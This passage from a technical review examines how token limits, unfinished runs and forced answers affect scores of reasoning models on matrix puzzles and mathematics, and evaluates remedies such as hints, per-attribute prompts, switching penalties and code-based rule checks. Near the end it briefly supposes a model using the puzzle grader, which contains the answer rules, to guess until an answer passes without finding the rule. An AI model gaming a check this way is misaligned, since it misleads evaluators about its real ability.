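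Token limits don't explain every missing answer. With reasoning off, GLM 4.5V got 2 of the 140 picture puzzles right, while guessing would get 17 or 18. By the same calculation, it gave a readable answer to at most about 11% of them, even though it had no long reasoning to use up the limit. It may have refused, described the picture instead of choosing an option, or answered in a form the program couldn't read. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9.3% on pictures is also below the 12.5% expected from guessing, but a guesser could easily score that low.

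The diagnosis works only for very low scores. GLM 4.6V's 32% with reasoning on could come from finishing every puzzle and getting 32% right, or from finishing half and getting 64% of those right.

### More tokens on I-RAVEN-X

Evaluators can vary the effort setting to see how much extra reasoning helps. Camposampiero and colleagues ran o3-mini at medium and high effort on ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles and on their version with ten cells per row.

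| Puzzles | Medium: average tokens | Medium: accuracy (%) | High: average tokens | High: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary I-RAVEN | 5,445 | 86.6 | 9,867 | 92.6 |
| Long rows, values up to 100 | 7,884 | 77.6 | 19,041 | 82.4 |
| Long rows, values up to 1,000 | 7,209 | 81.0 | 19,449 | 80.6 |

On the ordinary puzzles, high effort improved accuracy by 6 points. Across 100 puzzles, the model used about 442,000 extra tokens to get six more answers right, or about 74,000 tokens per additional correct answer. On the long rows with the widest range of values, it used 2.7 times as many tokens at high effort and was no more accurate.

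Every whole-puzzle score in the study is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each set has 500 puzzles. At that size, a difference of less than about 5 points on the long rows could be due to chance. The 6-point gain on ordinary puzzles is probably real, and the 4.8-point gain on the middle set is borderline. So extra effort helped on the easier puzzles but did not clearly help on the harder ones, the opposite of what one might expect if the hard puzzles simply needed more time.

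Token counts are a poor basis for comparing models. On the widest range, DeepSeek's R1 scored 82.8% with an average of 5,505 tokens, while o3-mini at high effort used 3.5 times as many and scored 80.6%.

A long run is also not a reliable sign that a model is failing. Camposampiero and colleagues combined random attributes with uncertain values, which brought both o3-mini and R1 close to chance. The average for o3-mini rose from 7,209 tokens to 18,482, but R1 averaged 7,147, fewer than the 8,912 it used with the random attributes alone, when it still solved most of the puzzles.

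An average token count also doesn't show how many runs went unfinished. An average of 18,482 tokens could come from runs that were all about that long, or from many short runs and a few very long ones. The study doesn't report how many runs finished, so its token counts can't show whether the models failed to settle on a rule.

### Would an unfinished run have finished?

The best data on this come from testing a small model on mathematics. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on 200 problems each from school arithmetic, competition problems, and the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

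They counted the tokens in the model's reasoning. When the count reached a set budget, a program forced the model's next token to be the marker that ends the reasoning. The budgets ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens. In another condition, the reasoning had no separate budget, but the whole output was still limited to 10,000 tokens.

On the two easier sets, a budget of 256 tokens was enough to reach at least 95% of the model's accuracy without a budget (74.0% and 62.5%). The budget needed for the competition problems is very uncertain, since its confidence interval covers every budget from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The budget limited only the reasoning, and the model could write out a full solution afterwards. It may have continued reasoning there, so these results don't establish Oladri and colleagues' conclusion that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough to determine the answer.

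The AIME runs without a reasoning budget fell into two groups:

| Group | Runs | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reasoning | 113 (56.5%) | 96.5 | about 4,100 |
| Still reasoning at 10,000 tokens | 87 (43.5%) | 11.5 | 10,000 |

Oladri and colleagues point out that stopping the second group early would save computation, and put the saving at about 43.5%. That figure is the group's share of the runs, but the group used about 870,000 of the 1.33 million tokens, or about 65%.

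About ten of the unfinished runs still counted as correct, so the program that extracted answers must have found the right one somewhere in their text. None of the unfinished runs on 30 newer problems was correct, so the researchers suggest that the model partly remembered the answers to the older ones. Alternatively, the model may have worked out the answer and kept going, which would be closer to the failure to settle on a rule in matrix puzzles.

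Difficulty explains only part of the split between finished and unfinished runs. A problem's position in the exam, which roughly tracks its difficulty, accounts for about 19% of the variation in whether a run finished. On the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished runs were correct and all 41 unfinished runs were wrong.

The researchers didn't test their claim that additional tokens don't rescue the unfinished runs. No run was allowed more than 10,000 tokens, and they acknowledge in their limitations that some runs might finish with substantially more. Finished runs averaged about 4,100 tokens, so the limit wasn't absurdly low, but it can't distinguish a run that needed 15,000 tokens from one that would never end.

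The model also output its most probable token at every step. DeepSeek advises against this for R1 models because it can cause repetition, and Pipis and colleagues found more looping at such settings. The 43.5% might therefore be much lower if tokens were sampled with some randomness.

A repeat of the experiment supports the same conclusion. On the same 200 problems with the same settings, 76 runs failed to finish instead of 87. Oladri and colleagues attribute the change to sampling variability, but the problems were the same and the model wasn't sampling at random. Tiny numerical differences in the computation may have changed the output of some runs. At least 11 problems with an unfinished run on the first attempt had a finished one on the second, so failing to finish wasn't a fixed property of the problem.

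They also tried to use the model's internal states during its first 300 tokens to predict which runs would fail to finish. The best predictor scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing, so it was too weak for deciding which runs to stop.

For matrix puzzles, an evaluator can test the token limit directly by letting unfinished runs continue to twice and then four times the original limit. If most of them finish with the right answer, the original limit was too low. If the model keeps returning to the same rules, more tokens probably won't help, and the evaluator can try new runs at a different temperature.

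### Forcing an answer

When a run reaches the token limit, a program can make the model answer from its reasoning so far. The evaluator can then score the unfinished run, but has to interpret the score with care.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They ran a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 both normally and with the reasoning section already filled in. In the second condition, they wrote there that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its solution. If either kind of run reached the token limit, a program closed the reasoning section if it was still open and added "Final Answer:".

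On problems from a 2023 American contest, with a budget of about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% when it skipped its reasoning section and 28.9% when it reasoned normally. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning did better on a single attempt. The model normally reasons for far longer than 700 tokens. In one worked example, it used 6,099 tokens with its reasoning section and 373 without, and got the right answer both ways. Most of the normal runs at 700 tokens therefore probably had to answer before they had finished reasoning.

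That example also shows when a forced answer is useful. The problem was to find the product of two numbers. The model derived the correct answer, 25, then considered whether the problem could be that simple. It tried values that didn't work, searched numerically for a solution and eventually returned to 25. A forced answer soon after the first derivation would probably have been correct.

Newer models finish more reliably, at least on exam questions. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, on five sets of multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and general knowledge. Only 68 of the 15,377 runs produced no valid answer. The researchers then cut the saved reasoning at various points and forced an answer if the model hadn't already given one.

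| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 53.4 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 77.1 |

These averages combine forced answers with answers from runs that had already finished. On 6,500 runs that the 1,500-token limit cut short, forced answers were correct 56.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% overall. Reporting only the combined figure therefore overstates how accurate forced answers are.

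The 56.4% can't be compared directly with the 53.4% for no reasoning, because the runs still going at 1,500 tokens were probably on harder questions. To measure what the reasoning contributed, the evaluator needs to test the model on those same questions without reasoning.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can make its answers worse than if it hadn't reasoned at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four models on AIME problems and reports that Gemini got 67% right with no reasoning but 17% when it had to answer from reasoning that had been cut short. So a wrong answer forced this way doesn't prove that the model had no usable rule.

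Another option is to give the unfinished trace to a second model and let it choose the answer. Wang and colleagues tried this with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. Given the same last 1,000 or so tokens of the cut runs, Jev chose correctly 65.0% of the time and the original models 57.0%. But Jev scored 68.0% across all the questions without seeing any reasoning, so much of its success may have come from its own knowledge. A second model that is good at matrix puzzles could likewise find a rule the first one had missed.

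In a circling run, the forced answer may depend on when the program forces it. The constructed trace described earlier alternates between "add 2", the sum rule and the parity rule. The model will probably answer 5 if forced to answer just after mentioning "add 2", and 4 if forced just after mentioning the sum rule. Forcing answers at several points is therefore more informative than forcing one at the end. If the answer is 5 every time, the model had settled on a rule but failed to stop, whereas switching between 5 and 4 means it hadn't settled on one.

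### What to report

Suppose two models attempt the same 200 puzzles, each with eight options, under the same output limit:

| Model | Finished | Correct | Accuracy over all puzzles | Accuracy among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 90 | 45% | 75% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

Model B is ahead on all puzzles and Model A is far ahead on the puzzles it finished. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recommend reporting both parts of the score, because

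accuracy over all puzzles = share finished × accuracy among finished runs

This is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for A and 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50 for B. They applied the method to 25 models on logic puzzles that require tracking the states of several people. Many models lost points mainly through wrong answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished and lost most of their points by running out of tokens. An ordinary accuracy score would not show this difference.

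Neither figure is enough to compare A with B. The 45% counts A's 80 unfinished runs as wrong. Random guesses on those puzzles would get about 10 right and raise A's score to 50%, which would erase B's lead.

The 75% may instead overstate A's ability, because A may have finished mainly the easy puzzles. The evaluator can check this against B's results on the same 120 puzzles. If B got 85 of them right (71%) and only 15 of the other 80, those 120 were easier, and A's advantage on them is only about four percentage points. If B got 60 of the 120 and 40 of the other 80, half of each group, A was better on the puzzles it finished.

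Forcing an answer on each of A's 80 unfinished runs helps show whether A had found the rule before the budget ran out. If about 10 answers are right, A may have been guessing. Guessing would get 16 or more right less than one time in 25. If 40 are right, A would score 65% overall, and its main problem on these puzzles was probably giving an answer rather than finding the rule.

Leaving out unfinished runs biases the results. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, found that two models had incomplete records for more than half of their runs, while two others had no incomplete records. Dropping the incomplete runs would have raised the scores of the weakest systems. The size of the token limit did not predict which models ran out. Two models had the same capacity of about a million tokens, but one had incomplete records for 0% of its runs and the other for 52.8%.

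Some studies count a run without an answer as wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) does this for models that reached its 32,768-token limit on legal documents. This scoring fairly measures how useful a model is under that limit, provided the report states that unanswered runs were counted as wrong.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of reasoning about preferences, gives three figures instead. Its models got 7,211 of 8,640 items right, and 185 responses hit the limit. Accuracy is 83.5% if those 185 count as wrong, 85.3% if they are left out, and 85.6% if they all count as right, so the unfinished runs could have changed the score by only about 2 points. For Model A, the same two extremes are 45% and 85%, which are too far apart for a firm conclusion.

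The study also grouped the items in sixes and gave credit only if all six answers were right. The score was 34.9% over all groups and 38.7% over complete groups. If every missing answer had been right, the score over all groups would have been 36.5%, so leaving out incomplete groups gives a higher score than the models could have reached.

For matrix puzzles, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

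1. State every control in use: the budget in the prompt, the effort setting, the hard limit, whether the limit includes the prompt, and the temperature.
2. Run a pilot with a generous limit to see how long finished runs usually are, then choose at least three limits, each double the last, with the longest well above that length.
3. For each run, record the number of tokens, why the text stopped, whether it contains a readable answer, and whether the answer is right.
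4. At each limit, report the share of runs that finished, the accuracy over all puzzles, the accuracy among finished runs, and the best case.
5. Force an answer from each unfinished run and report the results separately, alongside the same model's answers to the same puzzles without reasoning.

The second step doesn't need new runs for each limit if the model isn't told the limit. A run that finished after 9,000 tokens would have been unfinished at 8,000, so the evaluator can work out the scores at lower limits from the runs made at the highest one. Wang and colleagues cut saved reasoning in a similar way. This doesn't work for a budget stated in the prompt or for an effort setting, because either could change how the model reasons from the first token.

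Repeating only the unfinished runs with a higher limit also saves money, but it can make the final score hard to interpret. The responses in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* came from attempts with limits of 2,048, 3,072 and 6,144 tokens. An evaluator who combines limits in this way should report how many answers came from each, along with the score from the first attempt.

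## Getting a model to test a rule and answer

The easiest remedies to apply change only the prompt, though asking about each attribute separately takes more calls to the model. Other methods change how the model picks its next word, which requires an open model, or use a program to test the rules. Researchers have tried pattern hints and separate prompts for each attribute on matrix puzzles, but the evidence for most of the other remedies comes from mathematics, science questions and hidden-rule games. None of these studies measured whether a remedy reduced circling among rules, so the gains reported below are mostly in accuracy.

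### Hints and notes

If a model can't think of the right kind of rule, a hint about the possible patterns should help. Haznitrama and colleagues gave such hints to all ten of their models. They found no significant average effect and concluded that many models lack the core reasoning ability even with help. The table shows average accuracy, their reported p-values, and p-values recalculated from their published scores using the same test (a paired t-test).

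| Puzzles | Without hints (%) | With hints (%) | Reported p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, eight options | 47.0 | 49.4 | 0.177 | 0.18 |
| Text, free answer | 42.1 | 46.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Pictures, eight options | 24.4 | 24.0 | 0.666 | 0.67 |

The recalculation matches two of the reported values but not the one for free answers, and that reported value appears to be a mistake. Seven of the ten models improved on free answers, and GPT-5 and o4-mini each gained 11.5 points. This result narrowly misses 0.017, a strict significance threshold for testing three formats. The hints therefore probably helped somewhat when models had to build the answer, but there is no sign that they helped with pictures. A hint can't do much for a model that misreads the picture, and it could mislead a model if it leaves out the real rule.

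The same researchers tried another aid in their card-sorting test. Six models that had struggled with pictures of cards received notes on every turn about the current state and their actions so far. All six improved in the harder version, by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.052), and five improved in the easier version. The notes partly serve the same purpose as BETTERAVEN's goal monitor, which recorded the rules that had failed. The equivalent for a matrix puzzle would be a running list of rejected rules, but nobody seems to have tested this.

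### Prompts that ask for a test

In the number game, Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. After the evenly spaced 8 10 12, for example, it might try the unevenly spaced 8 9 15. With Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything DAX excludes. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a test that breaks the main rule, DAX, becomes an example of MED.

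The table shows the average percentage of hidden rules found.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The study's abstract reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this matches only the results for models with reasoning. When Qwen3-32B ran without reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered its success rate from 33% to 10%, and all its remaining successes came from its first guess. Tracking two rules at once may be too difficult for a model that has to answer immediately.

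Longer reasoning explains at most some of the gains. Qwen3-14B with reasoning rose from 34% to 58% under Dual-Goal while using almost the same number of tokens per turn (1,179 and 1,192). Better tests don't explain every gain either. QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59% under Think-in-Opposites, but the share of its tests that broke its own rule hardly changed. That gain is about seven games out of 80, so it could be due to chance.

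The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on tests produced under Think-in-Opposites, so that the models would behave this way without the prompt. The trained models improved on new number rules and on the Blicket test. They also got better at correcting mistakes in mathematics when the researchers told them an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the 2025 AIME problems, up from 33%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model weren't significant. The mathematics comparison didn't include a model trained on ordinary games, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The mathematics task also differs from a matrix test, where nobody tells the model that its first answer is wrong.

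Jin and colleagues designed a remedy for each of the three kinds of error in their theory:

- For badly chosen questions, a template makes the model identify the relevant objects, propose rules, and then check the rules against new cases.
- For mistakes in answering those questions, worked examples show reasoning that doesn't rely on calculation.
- For reasoning that goes on too long, there is a limit of 1,000 tokens.

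Combining the template, the worked examples and the token limit usually worked best on the researchers' hidden-rule games. In chess and the dice game, accuracy on several special rules rose by 20–40%. The template helped most in chess and blackjack, and the worked examples helped most in poker and the dice game. The token limit gave moderate gains in every game. A single remedy sometimes did better than the combination, which the researchers attribute to the steps interfering with one another.

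Two of these remedies would need changes for matrix puzzles. The worked examples discourage arithmetic because models overused it in the games, but arithmetic is one of the four rules in RAVEN, so copying those examples could make a model miss the right answer. A limit of 1,000 tokens would be far too short for many models, since o3-mini used more than 5,000 on average on ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, even at medium effort.

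Telling a model to persist doesn't seem to be enough. In their study of underthinking, Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek's R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 73.8% to 72.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The prompt also asked for brief responses, which may have worked against the instruction to persist.

### A sample prompt for matrix puzzles

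A more specific prompt could tell the model which comparison to make and when to stop. The following untested example is for grids of numbers in which the rules run along the rows.

```
Each cell lists three attributes: shape, size and colour.
Work on one attribute at a time, in that order.

1. Copy the attribute's values, row by row.
2. Name one rule that fits the whole first row.
3. Write the last value this rule predicts for the second row.
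   Compare it with the value in the grid.
4. If they differ, write "rejected" and name a different rule.
   Then repeat step 3. Return to a rejected rule only if you
   find a mistake in your copying or arithmetic.
5. If they match, and the rule fits the start of the third row,
   use it to fill the gap. Go on to the next attribute.

After the third attribute, give the three values and stop.
```

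On the number puzzle, a model that started with the sum rule would reject it at step 4 and move on to "add 2". Step 4 also lets the model return to a rejected rule if it has a specific reason, because an arithmetic mistake could otherwise make it discard the right rule permanently.

The prompt won't work if a rule connects two attributes, and it commits the model to the first rule that passes. A reasoning model might also keep going over the same ideas before it starts following the steps. To test the prompt, an evaluator should compare it with the ordinary prompt and with general advice of the same length on the same puzzles.

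### One attribute at a time

The evaluator can separate the attributes for the model by using the disentangled prompts described earlier, which show one attribute each. Hersche and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tested this on 500 I-RAVEN puzzles. In the version that used the most compute, they also took a majority vote over seven answers to each prompt.

| Method | Prompts answered per puzzle | GPT-4 (%) | Llama-3 70B (%) |
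|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes together | 1 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| One prompt per attribute | 3 | 91.4 | 83.2 |
| One prompt per attribute, seven votes | 21 | 93.2 | 84.8 |

In this breakdown, the 74.8% is the result without a vote, so most of GPT-4's improvement comes from separating the attributes. For 100 puzzles, separating them takes 200 extra answers and gets about 17 more puzzles right, or 12 answers for each. Voting then takes another 1,800 answers and gets about two more right, or 1,000 for each.

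Separating the attributes helped most with arithmetic rules. GPT-4's accuracy on these rules rose from 27.1% to 73.6%, with voting used in both cases. But adding 16 solved puzzles to the prompt lowered its overall score from 93.2% to 86.4%.

Many of the remaining errors look like a failure to check the earlier rows. The researchers found that 32 of 68 GPT-4 errors fitted a rule that it could have inferred from only part of the grid. In the earlier example, with rows 8 2 6, 1 0 1 and 8 7 ?, GPT-4's answer of 6 continues the last row in steps of −1, but neither of the first two rows follows that rule. GPT-4 wasn't reasoning at length here, so this is a case of settling on a rule too early, and checking the rule against the second row could have prevented the error.

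Voting can't correct an error that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model chooses only between 5 and 4 on the number puzzle, and its answers are independent. If it picks 5 in 60% of runs, a vote over seven runs gives 5 about 71% of the time. If it picks 5 in only 40% of runs, voting lowers this to 29%.

Another option is to run the model several times and keep the shortest response. On the 2024 AIME, Wang and colleagues compared this with voting, using 16 responses per problem. R1 averaged 73.8% on single responses, 79.7% with voting and 83.2% with the shortest response. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the figures were 61.3%, 68.9% and 77.5%.

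An evaluator could start several runs and stop them all as soon as one gives an answer. This could suit models that keep going back over the same rules, since a run that never settles on one won't finish first. But the method also favours runs that commit too early, and shorter runs aren't always better on matrices. When Camposampiero and colleagues combined random attributes with uncertain values, R1 used fewer tokens than with the random attributes alone and got far more puzzles wrong.

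### Penalising a change of idea

With an open model, the evaluator can make words such as "alternatively" less likely. Wang and colleagues call this a thought-switching penalty. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score z, which a standard formula turns into a probability. The penalty changes the score to

ẑ = z − α, if the token is a switching word and t < Ψ + β

ẑ = z, otherwise

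Here t is the current position in the text and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The penalty has strength α and applies for the first β tokens of each thought, after which the model can switch freely. The researchers chose α = 3 and β = 600 using the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams. At that strength, a switching word with a 50% chance of coming next drops to about 5%, while one with a 90% chance drops to about 31%, so the model can still switch when a switching word is very likely.

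| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Switching words without | Switching words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate science | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
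| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but R1's one-point gain could be chance, even with 32 responses to each of the 30 problems. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, while R1 used less than half as many as before and barely improved. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains needn't closely match the reductions. Still, this suggests that frequent switching wasn't what limited R1's accuracy.

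The penalty might do little to reduce circling on matrices. In the constructed trace described earlier, the model needs to test its rules on the second row, and staying longer with "add 2" won't help if it only rechecks the first row. The penalty also discourages useful checks that begin with the penalized words, such as "Alternatively, let me try this on the second row".

### Intervening only on promising ideas

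*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is more selective, intervening only when the model is leaving an idea that looks good. Whenever the model writes a phrase that signals a switch, a second model, trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning, rates the idea being abandoned. If the rating is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch, adds a sentence encouraging the main model to explore the idea further, and lets it continue. The program does this at most three times per problem.

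SmartSwitch was tested on five open models in mathematics. It raised QwQ-32B's score from 79.5% to 86.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 exam. On the 2024 exam, a small model distilled from R1 scored 28.9% unaided, 29.0% with a prompt to explore each idea thoroughly, 31.3% with the switching penalty and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. SmartSwitch usually shortened responses too. Choosing when to intervene seems to matter, since intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered the small model's 2025 score from 20.0% to 18.9%.

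However, the results depend implausibly heavily on the threshold. For QwQ-32B on the 2024 exam, they were:

| Threshold | No intervention | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.5 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 |

All five models did best with the scorer's threshold at exactly 0.70. Three of them did clearly worse at 0.69 and 0.71 than with no intervention. It is hard to see why a change of 0.01 would matter so much.

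The scores may also come from fewer runs than the paper describes. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged 32 responses per problem, but every SmartSwitch score on the 30-problem exams corresponds to a whole number of problems. An average over 32 responses would rarely do that, so these look like single runs. If so, QwQ-32B's gain on the 2024 exam is about two problems.

There is still some evidence that the method helps. On the 2025 exam, the researchers also tried three other ways of dividing the reasoning into ideas. The gains were smaller, but no model did worse than it had without the method. Repeating the test with more problems and a threshold fixed in advance would show how much of the improvement is real.

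For matrix puzzles, a program could replace the scorer by checking whether the rule the model is abandoning fits both complete rows. This would be more reliable than judging how promising an idea looks, but intervening would also reveal to the model that its rule had passed the check.

### Letting a program run the check

The evaluator can also have a program do all the checking. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), a language model first proposes rules in words and then writes each one as a program, which a computer can run on the examples. Sampling several rules, and several programs for each rule, was enough to solve the tasks but could be extremely costly. Tests with either step removed suggested that both help. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), another early study of this approach, a model proposes rules and then refines them.

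In their survey *From Reasoning to Learning*, He and Chen (2025) explain that code is useful here because it gives a definite result, while readers can draw different consequences from a rule in words. They also warn that a solver that applies rules unreliably may keep a wrong rule or discard a right one. A model that miscounts a string discards a right rule, and a program would avoid that mistake.

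For the number puzzle, a model might write these three functions. Each takes the first two numbers in a row and predicts the third.

```
def add_two(a, b):  return b + 2
def total(a, b):    return a + b
def lookup(a, b):   return 6 if a == 2 else 7
```

Running them on the rows gives:

| Function | First row (given: 6) | Second row (given: 7) | Missing cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_two` | 6 | 7 | 5 |
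| `total` | 6 | 8 | rejected |
| `lookup` | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The program automatically runs the check that decides between "add 2" and the sum. It can also keep a list of rejected rules and stop the search when a rule passes, so the model cannot keep comparing the same candidates.

The third function stores the two given answers, so it passes both checks and then predicts the wrong value. One way to catch this is to show the model only the first row when it writes the function, then run the function on the second. A function that stored only the first answer would predict 6 for the second row and fail. But some rules, such as a distribution of three, are hard to recognise from one row.

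The method also can't test a rule that the model never proposes, and the model may translate a good rule into faulty code. The computation required grows quickly too. With five rules per attribute and four programs per rule, a puzzle with three attributes needs 60 programs.

The program must use only the given cells. If the model could test its answers with the grading function of Haznitrama and colleagues, which contains the rules for the missing cell, it could keep guessing until an answer passed, without finding the rule.

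### When commitment makes things worse

All these remedies can make a model keep a wrong rule. A model that starts with the sum rule may stay with it and answer 4, when it would otherwise have later noticed the 7 in the second row. Forcing an answer at the token limit carries a similar risk.

An invented example shows how a better score can hide this. Suppose that a model attempts 100 puzzles, first without help and then with a remedy that makes it commit sooner:

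| Result | Unaided | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 55 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Unfinished | 30 | 0 |

Of the 30 previously unfinished runs, 15 are now right and 15 are wrong. The model also gets ten puzzles wrong that it used to get right, because it no longer corrects early mistakes. The score rises by five points, but accuracy among finished runs falls from 71% to 55%.

The totals don't show those ten losses, so the evaluator has to compare the results puzzle by puzzle, preferably over several runs, since some answers will change by chance. Zhang and colleagues did a comparison like this for one 14-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME. The model kept all its correct answers and corrected 20% of its wrong ones, about two problems.

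### Reporting aided scores separately

A remedy also changes what the test measures, because the evaluator now does part of the work.

| Remedy | What the evaluator supplies | What the score no longer fully tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern hints | Possible kinds of rule | Thinking of the right kind |
| One prompt per attribute | The attributes, already separated | Keeping track of several rules |
| Switching penalty or SmartSwitch | Pressure to stay with an idea | Deciding when to change ideas |
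| Rule checking by code | The result of each check | Noticing that a rule conflicts with the grid |

Mixing aided and unaided scores can reverse a ranking. On ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, for example, GPT-4 did better than R1 only when GPT-4 had a separate prompt for each attribute.

An evaluator should therefore report the unaided score first, then each aided score separately on the same puzzles, along with the total tokens used, including those from extra calls or a second model. The evaluator should also report the number of right, wrong and unfinished runs with and without aid, and how many puzzles the model solved without aid but got wrong with it.

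Reporting a remedy this way can also help diagnose the failure. If accuracy rises only when a program checks the rules, the model was able to propose the right rule but didn't test it reliably. If the model still doesn't answer after receiving the program's confirmation that a rule fits, the remaining problem is committing to an answer.
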